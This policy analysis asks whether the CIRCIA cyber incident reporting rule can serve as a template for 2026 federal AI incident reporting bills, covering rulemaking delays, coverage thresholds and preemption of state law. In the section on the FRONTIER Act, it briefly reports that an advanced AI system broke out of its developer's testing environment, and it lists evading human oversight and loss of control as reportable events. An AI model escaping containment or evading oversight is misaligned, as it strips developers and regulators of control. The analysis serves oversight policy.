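# The CIRCIA cyber incident reporting rule as a template for federal AI incident reporting

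## What CIRCIA requires and why AI legislation resembles it

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a US law that requires companies running critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and telephone networks, to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress outlined the requirement and told CISA to write the details into a regulation. That regulation was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026, so no company yet had to report under CIRCIA.

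In 2026, members of the House of Representatives proposed two bills that would create a comparable duty for artificial intelligence. The bills would require developers of the most capable AI models to tell the Department of Commerce about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one. Anyone designing such a regime has to make choices that Congress and CISA have already faced with CIRCIA, and some of the results are now visible.

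### From voluntary to mandatory reporting

Before CIRCIA, the government relied mostly on companies to report cyber incidents voluntarily. Some reporting duties existed, but each covered only part of the economy, and no agency could see incidents across all sectors. In *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), a cybersecurity executive says that other such laws apply either to publicly traded companies or to a single sector. Defence contractors, for instance, report to the Department of Defense under a clause in their contracts.

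Two attacks made that gap hard to ignore. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to network-management software from the Texas company SolarWinds and used it to enter federal agencies and private firms. Nobody noticed for months, until the security company FireEye found the code in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network. FireEye chose to go public, though no general law required it to tell the government. In May 2021 a criminal gang hit Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. CISA's acting director told a Senate committee that month that the agency had heard about the attack from the FBI, not from Colonial.

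The argument for a mandate is that an agency relying on voluntary reports learns only of the attacks that victims choose to disclose, and cannot warn potential targets about the others. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in November 2026 that "one organization's detection is another's protection." Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure and added urgency, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). President Biden signed CIRCIA in March 2022.

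CIRCIA imposes two main duties. A covered entity, meaning an organisation that must report under the statute, has to report a qualifying cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain. It must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was not serious enough to require a report.

CIRCIA also requires organisations to send a supplemental report when they learn something substantially new. CISA can subpoena organisations that don't report. Organisations that report get legal protection for what they submit. A council chaired by the Department of Homeland Security works on harmonization, which means aligning the definitions, deadlines and forms of different reporting laws so that one incident needs fewer separate reports.

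Private companies still report cyber incidents under the voluntary system that Congress set out to replace in 2022. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. Everyone else may report voluntarily, and an existing programme can shield what they send from public disclosure. CISA announced a more detailed online reporting form on 9 November, but the announcement did not mention CIRCIA or say whether companies will use the same form once they are required to report.

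### How a statute becomes a binding duty

The gap between the law of 2022 and the position in 2026 makes sense only with some knowledge of how American regulation works. Congress often settles a duty in outline and instructs an agency to supply the rest. The agency cannot simply announce its answer. It goes through a sequence that usually takes years:

1. Congress passes a statute, which gives the agency its authority and often a deadline.
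2. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its reasoning and an estimate of the costs.
3. Companies, trade associations, other agencies and members of the public send written comments. The agency has to consider them and answer the significant ones.
4. The agency revises the rule and sends it to the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that reviews important regulations.
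5. The agency publishes the final rule, which takes effect on a stated later date.

CIRCIA has reached the fourth stage. CISA published its proposed rule on 4 April 2024. According to the agency's regulatory agenda, many commenters wanted the rule to cover less, require less work from companies and fit better with other federal agencies' existing reporting duties. CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule and sent a text to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November. The executive order governing these reviews allows 90 days, which would run to 30 December, but the White House and the agency can extend the period.

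During this review, White House officials can ask for changes, and outside groups can request meetings to argue for them. A client notice from the law firm Wiley Rein, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, described the review as a chance for last-minute engagement.

The text under review is not public, so descriptions of what CIRCIA requires draw on either the statute or the 2024 proposal. The statute sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, which CISA cannot change. Much of the finer detail, including the size thresholds that determine which companies must report, comes from the proposal, and CISA may have changed it since. In the autumn of 2026, lawyers advising companies were still working from the proposal because they had nothing newer.

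### The federal AI texts of 2026

The AI proposals are at a much earlier stage of the same process, since Congress has passed none of them. They concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Because capability is hard to define in law, drafters usually rely on the amount of computation used to train the model. The most developed of the 2026 bills sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any substantial later modification. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers, would need about three years to reach that total. Few companies train models on that scale.

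On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of the three federal texts, a 269-page discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft to collect objections before introducing a bill, and Obernolte and Trahan both said they expected to make changes.

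The draft covered much more than incident reporting, including workforce policy and international standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, including how they respond to critical safety incidents. Frontier AI laws and bills usually use "critical safety incident" to mean an event that a developer must report, though they define it differently. The draft came out a few days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Those reviews are voluntary, so federal AI policy in June 2026 was roughly where federal cyber policy had been before CIRCIA.

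Three weeks later, on 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much shorter bill that deals only with reporting. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a listed event had occurred. The Secretary would decide by regulation which models and developers the duty covers. In July, the legislation tracker LegiScan showed that the bill had gone to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and that Moran was its only sponsor (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

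The six members behind the June draft introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), H.R. 9925, on 23 July. They had developed it as part of the wider June framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the bill's other provisions. Every frontier developer, meaning any company that has trained or begun to train a model above the computing threshold, would have to report critical safety incidents. Larger developers would have further duties, including public safety frameworks and annual audits, and the Secretary of Commerce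 could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill thus makes incident reporting part of a fairly complete regulatory system, while Moran's bill covers only incident reporting.

An incident also added some momentum to the FRONTIER Act. At the bill's introduction, Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and argued that such events should not be kept secret. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September, and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. This is probably the incident Houchin described. The sponsors had published their framework seven weeks before the bill, so the incident can explain some of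 the urgency but not the basic design, which limits the comparison with Colonial Pipeline.

As of early September, the bill's last action was still its July referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Other members are preparing legislation that could compete with it or complement it. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline for AI safety legislation, which is an earlier stage than a discussion draft (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

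### The state laws at stake

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have all enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Trahan's office names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which would displace state law with federal law. Under that clause, no state could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing state duties would survive, but it seems clear enough that the sponsors intend to preempt those too. State attorneys general could still request the federal reports and help enforce the federal duty.

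The June draft, by contrast, would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The sponsors respond that a single national standard is better than fifty separate state standards. Moran's bill has no preemption clause, so a developer could end up reporting the same event to Commerce and to several states.

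CIRCIA's history matters more to this dispute than either side has acknowledged in public statements about the bills. If Congress displaced state reporting duties immediately, but the federal duty had to wait for a late regulation as CIRCIA's has, developers might have no binding duty to report to anyone for some years.

### Where the comparison comes from

The sponsors of the AI bills do not invoke CIRCIA. Moran's bill does not cite it, and neither Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act nor Obernolte's announcement mentions it. The comparison is therefore based on similarities between the texts.

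Moran's bill closely resembles CIRCIA. Both measure the reporting deadline from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and both let it file a first report with incomplete facts and add to it later. Both exempt reports from public-records requests and preserve legal privilege. One clause in Moran's bill keeps out of court any material "created for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting" a report, and CIRCIA's protection for reports uses almost the same words. These similarities make it likely that Moran's staff worked from CIRCIA or a text derived from it, though they do not prove it, because legislative drafters often reuse standard language.

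The FRONTIER Act resembles CIRCIA less closely. Its vocabulary, including the term "critical safety incident", matches that of California's SB 53, and Trahan's office calls the state statutes "closely related". It shares CIRCIA's general arrangement, in which Congress creates the duty to report and one federal office both receives the reports and writes the rules.

A company that reports under CIRCIA is normally the victim of someone else's crime. An AI developer will sometimes be a victim too, as when an intruder steals a model, but at other times it will be reporting an incident that its own product caused. In those cases, the developer has more reason to keep quiet, and the government has more reason to use the report against it. Provisions that worked well for victims may need changing for these developers.

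Even so, the designer of either regime has to settle the same matters:

- How much Congress writes into the statute, and how much it leaves to the agency and its rulemaking.
- Which organisations must report. One estimate puts the number under CIRCIA's proposed rule at about 316,000; for frontier AI it is a handful.
- Which events are serious enough to report, and whether a near miss or a newly discovered dangerous capability counts as an event at all.
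- When the clock starts, how long it runs, and what a company has to include while it is still finding out what happened.
- Whether one report can satisfy several federal agencies, and the states as well.
- How far the law protects a report from disclosure and from use in court, and what the government can do about a company that fails to send one.
- What staff, systems and authority the receiving office needs if it is to do anything useful with what arrives.

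## Dividing the work between Congress and the agency

Congress wrote some parts of CIRCIA in enough detail for companies to follow directly and left CISA to fill in others by regulation. In one sentence of the statute, Congress also made the entire duty to report wait for that regulation. This is the main reason companies still had no duty to report under CIRCIA more than four and a half years after President Biden signed it.

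### What Congress settled and what it left open

Congress set both of CIRCIA's reporting deadlines in statute (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*) and barred CISA's director from requiring incident reports any sooner.

Congress wrote the enforcement procedure too. If CISA's director has reason to believe that a company failed to report, the director first asks the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. Congress also put the main limits on how the government may use a report in the statute, so CISA cannot weaken them by regulation.

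Congress left the choice of who must report almost entirely to CISA. The statute limits the requirement to critical infrastructure but does not name the types of company covered. It requires CISA to consider how much harm disrupting an organisation would cause, how likely attackers are to target it, and how far a breach there would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure elsewhere. A hospital could not tell from these factors whether it had to report.

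Congress settled much of the question of which incidents count. The statute sets a minimum that includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a disruption of business operations, and unauthorised access through a compromised supplier. The four criteria in CISA's 2024 proposal, summarised in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), follow that minimum quite closely. In two years of preparation, CISA added detail and examples but did not change the test much.

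Congress set some of the required contents of a report and left the rest to CISA. For ransom payments, it wrote a closed list of nine items, such as the date, the amount and the payment instructions. For cyber incidents, it listed six items that CISA's rule must include "to the extent applicable and available", and CISA can add others.

The trouble came from the provision on timing, under which the duties to report incidents and ransom payments, send supplemental reports and preserve data "take effect on the dates prescribed in the final rule". Congress set deadlines for the rule but no fallback date on which the duties would start if CISA missed them. A court can sometimes order a late agency to act, but only if somebody sues, and the companies most directly affected by this rule had little reason to hurry it.

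### The rulemaking from 2022 to 2026

CIRCIA became law on 15 March 2022. Congress gave CISA 24 months to publish a proposed rule and 18 months from that publication to issue the final rule.

CISA began by publishing a request for information in September 2022, which stayed open for 60 days, and holding listening sessions with each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026), about 730 people attended the sessions and the agency received about 130 comments. CISA published the proposed rule on 4 April 2024, 20 days late. In *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), it asked for comments by 3 June and planned no further public meetings. It later extended the comment period to 90 days and received about 300 comments.

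The deadline for the final rule was therefore 4 October 2025, but CISA had given up on that date by the summer. On 15 August, Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that a new regulatory agenda, which had appeared briefly on a White House website, scheduled the rule for May 2026. The administration formally released the agenda on 4 September, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*.

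In February 2026 CISA announced seven online town halls for 9 March to 2 April, without reopening the formal comment period. It had to cancel them when funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed. *Town Hall Meetings To Provide Input on Cyber Incident Reporting* (CISA, 2026) set new dates on 26 May, and CISA held the meetings from 15 to 18 June. By then the May target had passed. A new agenda on 3 July set a September target for publication. CISA missed that too, and sent the text to the White House on 1 October.

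The review had been open for nearly six weeks when Mascellino reported on it in November. The White House often clears final rules within a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

The delay has also left Congress with less information. CISA's director has to brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and the trends in them, but the first briefing isn't due until 60 days after the rule takes effect.

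### Why the rule is late

Congress planned for most of the wait. Its two deadlines add up to 42 months, and CISA took about 54 and a half months to send a final text to the White House. Only the extra year, nearly all of which came after October 2025, needs explaining.

The evidence points most clearly to how much Congress delegated. In its notice for the town halls, CISA asked for suggestions on 14 topics. Eight concerned which organisations the rule should cover, including whether to use company size as a criterion at all. None concerned the length of the two deadlines, which Congress had fixed. The statute had left coverage more open than any other matter, and CISA was still seeking advice on it nearly four years after enactment.

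Representative Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, also objected to CISA's draft rule, calling it "not good" and not what Congress had intended. According to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), he complained that companies already had many reporting duties and that CIRCIA was supposed to be "the one". House appropriators, also under Republican leadership, were meanwhile urging CISA to finish promptly. Congress would have left less to argue about if it had defined the covered entities itself.

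What the commenters wanted probably mattered more than how many comments there were. Three hundred is modest for a rule with this reach, and some federal rulemakings attract millions. CISA cited extensive comments and a goal of streamlining the rule when it moved the target to May 2026, according to Baird Holm's *Incident reporting rules scheduled to be released in September*. The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reports that officials planned to adjust the process after a backlash from industry. Two days before the submission, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). All of this work concerned choices that Congress had left to the agency.

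It is harder to judge how much the change of administration contributed. The comment period closed in early July 2024, and the Biden administration left office six and a half months later without issuing a final rule. The Trump administration had another eight and a half months before the statutory deadline, but its first regulatory agenda postponed the rule to May 2026. New officials often want to reconsider a rule their predecessors drafted. These officials also chose to hold town halls, and Byte Back's *CISA announces rescheduled virtual town hall meetings for CIRCIA rulemaking* (2026) points out that no law required them. The change of administration is therefore a plausible cause, but CISA's notice attributes the meetings to industry requests for more engagement and does not mention the transition.

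The shutdown certainly caused some delay. MeriTalk reported that when CISA postponed the town halls, it said the final rule would probably slip as a result. But the last meeting took place 11 weeks after its original date, about a fifth of the time between the missed deadline and the submission to the White House. The shutdown also began months after the missed deadline. The May target already looked doubtful before the cancellation, because the original timetable left at most two months between the last town hall and the end of May to revise the rule and complete the White House review.

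Staffing is the weakest of the usual explanations for the delay, since there is no public evidence that vacancies held up this rule. A short-staffed agency might well write rules more slowly, and CISA still had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

### The same schedule for an AI statute

If Congress enacted an AI incident reporting statute with CIRCIA's structure on 1 July 2027 and gave the rulemaking to an office that worked at CISA's pace, the dates would be as follows.

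| Step | CIRCIA | AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 15 March 2022 | 1 July 2027 |
| Deadline for the proposed rule | 15 March 2024 | 1 July 2029 |
| Proposed rule published | 4 April 2024 | 21 July 2029 |
| Deadline for the final rule | 4 October 2025 | 21 January 2031 |
| Final text sent to the White House | 1 October 2026 | 17 January 2032 |
| End of a 90-day review | 30 December 2026 | 16 April 2032 |

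A major rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication. If the review lasted the full 90 days, developers would not have to report until about June 2032, almost five years after enactment.

Removing the avoidable delays would help less than one might expect. Without the 11 weeks CISA lost to the shutdown, the text would reach the White House in early November 2031. If the office met every deadline and used all the time Congress allowed, the final rule would appear on 1 January 2031. An AI statute that borrowed CIRCIA's deadlines would take three and a half years to produce a final rule even if nothing went wrong. By then, developers would be several generations past the models Congress had in mind.

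I would not treat June 2032 as a forecast. An AI rule would apply to a handful of developers, so the agency would have far fewer companies to consult and would not need separate criteria for 16 sectors. But CISA already existed in 2022 and was receiving voluntary reports, whereas the office in the FRONTIER Act would have to start from nothing.

Of the AI bills introduced in 2026, Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* is the most likely to repeat CIRCIA's delay, because no developer could know that it had to report until the Secretary of Commerce issued regulations defining the bill's coverage.

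### How the FRONTIER Act divides the work

The FRONTIER Act puts much more into the statute. It uses the computing threshold to identify the developers who must report, and it lists four kinds of critical safety incident. It sets a 72-hour deadline and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate violation. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it.

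The bill also requires three sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers publish;
- licensing rules for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties.

None of these deals with incident reports, for which the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" make rules on formats and procedures. A report must give the date of the incident, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved a model in internal use. Any more specific requirement depends on a regulation that the Under Secretary doesn't have to write. The first reports could therefore contain little detail, and two developers might describe similar incidents in ways that are hard to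 compare.

An advantage of the optional rulemaking is that the duty to report does not have to wait for it. Developers would submit their 72-hour reports through a confidential mechanism, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up. They would also have a separate duty to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that duty does not depend on the mechanism.

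Building a reporting form is much easier than writing a regulation, and CISA released its new voluntary form while the CIRCIA rule was still under review. But the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires agencies to seek public comment and White House approval before they collect information, which usually takes several months. Congress exempted CIRCIA from that law's main procedures. The FRONTIER Act's sections on rulemaking and reporting contain no such exemption, and the procedures would probably apply because members of the public, as well as developers, could use the reporting mechanism. Congress could avoid the delay simply by copying CIRCIA's exemption.

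All three regulations are due within 180 days of enactment, which seems unrealistic given that CISA needed more than two years to publish a single proposal. Each regulation has to go through ordinary rulemaking. A comment period as long as CISA's and a full White House review would take 90 days each, leaving no time to draft the proposal or read the comments. The Under Secretary could shorten the comment period, but would also be hiring staff and writing all three rules at once.

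Missing the deadlines would delay some of the bill's requirements but not others. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks a year after enactment even if the rule on frameworks were late, because the bill lists what a framework must contain. But the largest developers would not have to hire an independent verification organisation until the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. Licensing depends on the rules, so late rules would delay verification, just as CIRCIA's late rule has delayed incident reporting.

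### What the long consultation achieved

Some of the time CISA took was useful. Two months after publishing its proposal, CISA had to correct the criteria for transport companies. Its criteria for chemical companies relied on the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal security programme that had lost its legal authority in 2023. By 2026 CISA was considering an Environmental Protection Agency programme as a substitute, and it wanted to know whether its size threshold would capture the right oil and gas companies. If CISA had rushed out a binding rule in 2022, companies might have had to follow requirements with mistakes like these.

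Some participants in the June town halls raised a more serious problem. According to Fein and colleagues, they warned that detailed reports would gather information about companies' systems, defences and unrepaired weaknesses in one place, where it would attract attackers. CISA said it was open to suggestions for narrowing the reports' contents. A similar concern applies to AI, since a report on how an intruder stole a model might help another intruder. Companies are well placed to spot such risks because they know their own systems better than the agency does.

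Consultation can also make a rule more durable, because an agency that has explained its reasoning and answered objections is better able to defend the rule in court. Mistakes in a final CIRCIA rule would take time to fix, because Congress required CISA to go through notice and comment again for any amendment.

Still, the benefits of consultation seem to have diminished. CISA heard from the affected sectors in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and in the last round many participants wanted a narrower rule, as earlier commenters had. The agency kept asking them for specific wording and objective criteria, which suggests it already understood the objections but needed workable alternatives. By then, it might have learned more from a year of actual reports.

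Companies also have an interest in delay itself. This is a bigger concern for frontier AI because a few developers have most of the relevant expertise and would probably submit most of the informed comments.

### Ways to bring the duty forward

Congress can start the reporting duty on a fixed date. California did this with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law required developers to report critical safety incidents from 1 January 2026. Developers did not have to wait for a state agency to define those incidents because the law already did.

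The drawback is that legislators have to get the text right the first time. The FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident without defining the phrase, and a developer that guesses wrong could face penalties that accrue daily. The bill also refers several times to lettered subsections of its definitions section, which has only numbered paragraphs. The letters match the numbers, so the meaning is clear enough. The sponsors can easily correct the error now, but after enactment a correction would take another act of Congress.

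Besides a fixed date, Congress would have needed to put default definitions in CIRCIA that applied until the agency replaced them. Without them, companies would still not have known whether the law covered them. For incidents, Congress could have used the minimum it had already written. For covered entities, it might have started with organisations that federal agencies already regulated for security, and let CISA add others later. Such defaults will be too broad in some places and too narrow in others, and whoever benefits from them will resist any change.

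An interim final rule can also save time. It binds immediately, and the agency takes comments afterwards and then revises it. Agencies can issue one on their own initiative only if they show good cause for skipping the usual notice, and courts tend to read that exception narrowly, so it is safer for Congress to authorise it in the statute. CIRCIA instead required a proposed rule first.

In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim final rules on security at chemical plants, and the department published them in April 2007. CISA later used these standards in its CIRCIA proposal. But after issuing the rules, the department took years to review and approve the plants' security plans. An interim rule also forces companies to spend money complying with requirements that may change a year later.

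For frontier AI, a fixed start date with default definitions looks like the best of these options. CISA had to sort very different organisations across 16 sectors, a task Congress understandably did not attempt itself, but Congress could define frontier developers in one sentence with a computing threshold. The handful of companies covered could call the receiving office when unsure whether something counts. The Under Secretary could then improve the definitions and the form through ordinary rulemaking, based on the reports received, and Congress could waive penalties for honest mistakes during the first year.

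If the same statute preempts state reporting laws, Congress could delay the preemption until the federal office is ready to receive reports, so that California's reporting duty stays in force until then.

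## Deciding who must report

CISA proposed to apply CIRCIA's reporting duty to about 316,000 organisations, while the AI bills would cover only a handful of developers. Most of CISA's difficulties with coverage came from the number and variety of the organisations covered, so an AI regime can avoid them. But CIRCIA requires the victim of an attack to report, and the victim usually knows about the damage, while the AI bills would rely on the model's developer, who may not know about it.

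### CIRCIA's two routes to coverage

Under the statute, a covered entity must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, healthcare, financial services or information technology. CISA interpreted the sectors using planning documents written jointly by industry and government. The food and agriculture document includes 935,000 restaurants and other food service businesses and 2.1 million farms. CISA concluded that the vast majority of the country's roughly 35 million businesses and other legal entities belong to some sector. It gave law firms, advertising firms and think tanks as examples of entities that generally do not.

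Under the proposed rule, an organisation in one of the sectors has to report only if it meets at least one of two tests.

One test is size. An organisation would have to report if it exceeded the limit that the federal Small Business Administration sets for its industry, even if nothing it runs is critical. Depending on the industry, the limit is between 100 and 1,500 employees or between $2.25 million and $47 million in annual revenue. The agency sets these limits mainly to decide which companies can compete for government contracts reserved for small businesses.

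The other test is a list of sector-specific criteria that apply regardless of size. A hospital would have to report if it had at least 100 beds, or if it was a critical access hospital, typically the only source of emergency care in a rural area. A technology company would have to report if it knowingly supplied the federal government. The rule would cover the whole organisation if any part of it met a criterion. If a company owned 20 chemical plants and only five met the chemical criterion, it would still have to report a serious incident at any of the other 15.

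To estimate how many organisations the rule would cover, CISA counted those meeting each criterion and added the counts, which gave 351,383. Some organisations meet several criteria, so CISA cut the total by 10% to 316,244. The 10% is an assumption, and CISA acknowledged that many of the defence contractors on its list probably also appear under manufacturing, transport or information technology. If the true overlap were 25%, the total would be about 264,000.

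Four of the sector-specific groups make up two thirds of the estimate: defence contractors (72,000), communications providers (about 64,000), financial firms (about 39,000) and critical manufacturers (about 38,000). The size test accounts for only about 32,000.

### The objections and CISA's reasons

The commenters who wanted the rule to cover less had some support in Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that lawmakers also criticized the draft before CISA decided to delay the final rule. Garbarino, who said the draft was not what Congress had intended, had co-sponsored the House version of CIRCIA in 2021.

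CISA answers the question of congressional intent by pointing to the statute's phrase "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector". The presidential directive that lists the sectors also defines critical infrastructure itself, so Congress could easily have limited the duty to organisations that own or operate it. This is hard to fault as a reading of the text.

Many critics object to the size test in particular, because a large company isn't necessarily a critical one. CISA agrees with that premise but gives several reasons for covering large companies anyway:

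- It needs many reports to spot trends and send out warnings, and an attack on an unimportant company can reveal a technique that attackers will soon use on an important one.
- The statute limits which incidents CISA can ask about, so a narrow definition of covered entities as well would leave it with too few reports.
- Large organisations can more easily handle an incident and report it at the same time.
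- Attackers hit large organisations disproportionately often. CISA cites data from the telecommunications company Verizon in which organisations with more than 1,000 employees suffered 41% of the incidents where Verizon knew the victim's size. Only about 0.1% of American employers are that large.

The Verizon figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It was 23.5% in the previous year's data, and such a jump suggests that it depends heavily on which incidents reach Verizon. Large companies are also better at detecting attacks, so they are probably overrepresented in any such sample. The argument about needing enough reports is stronger, although CISA admits it cannot say at what point another report stops being worth its cost.

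Some companies wanted an even lower size threshold. Before CISA wrote its proposal, SolarWinds, a victim of the 2020 attack, recommended covering every organisation with 50 or more employees.

At the June 2026 town halls, many participants called for dropping the size test altogether. Fein and colleagues report that CISA did not commit to narrowing the definition, and they expect the final requirements to stay close to the proposal.

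Dropping the size test would also reduce the rule's coverage less than its critics seem to expect. It would remove at most a tenth of the covered entities, and CISA said in 2024 that it would write new criteria to bring many of them back, including large food producers and retailers. To cut the total substantially, CISA would have to narrow the criteria for defence, communications, finance or manufacturing. It may have done so in the final text, which is not yet public.

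The proposed test would be expensive to apply, even for organisations that it doesn't cover. CISA estimated that about 12.9 million of these organisations would each spend around 16 minutes working out that they had no duty to report, at a combined cost of $432 million. Covered entities would spend $502 million to learn the rule initially.

### The thresholds in the AI bills and state laws

A test based on computing power avoids nearly all of that cost, because a company knows whether it has carried out one of the world's largest training runs. The FRONTIER Act uses such a test to decide who must report incidents and adds financial thresholds for heavier duties.

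| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework; commission an annual audit; register with the Under Secretary |
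| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an independent verification organisation for continuing assessment |

The duty to report incidents applies to companies regardless of revenue, which makes sense because a thief can steal a model from a company that has never sold anything. Reporting an incident is also much cheaper than an annual audit, so there is less reason to exempt small companies.

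California's SB 53 has the same computing threshold and also requires every frontier developer to report incidents. It has only one higher tier, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI development would therefore be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same computing and $500 million revenue thresholds.

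Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act leaves the cutoff to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to establish "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that exceed them. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model could do the things the bill makes reportable, such as evading human oversight or helping someone build a biological weapon. This comes closer to measuring danger than a count of computing operations does, but a developer might have to test a model thoroughly before knowing whether the law applied.

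CISA considered an approach similar to designation for CIRCIA. The government keeps a list of organisations where a cyberattack could cause a regional or national catastrophe, and several commenters suggested using it to define covered entities. CISA declined, partly because the list changes every year and companies would not know whether to prepare to report. This is a smaller problem with a handful of AI developers, since the Secretary could tell each one whether it is covered.

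### Four cases

The table shows whether four kinds of organisation would have to report an incident.

| Organisation | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | AI Incident Reporting Act | CIRCIA proposed rule (cyber incidents only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory without revenue | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not |
| Company fine-tuning an open-weight model | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, if the changes take the model over a threshold | Depends on its size and customers |
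| Cloud host or hospital that suffers harm from someone else's model | No | No | No | Often |

Every test covers a large laboratory that trains the biggest models and earns billions of dollars from them, except possibly the test in Moran's bill, because the Secretary has not yet written its thresholds.

Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 before it had anything to sell. Suppose a similar company has raised $3 billion, spent $2 billion of it and trained a model above the computing threshold, but has no product or revenue. It would owe incident reports under the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, and probably under the RAISE Act, whose amended definitions follow those in SB 53.

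The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a developer without enough of both would escape them. A developer has to add its affiliates' figures to its own, so a laboratory with a rich parent company should not escape. But the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and the sponsors should fix it.

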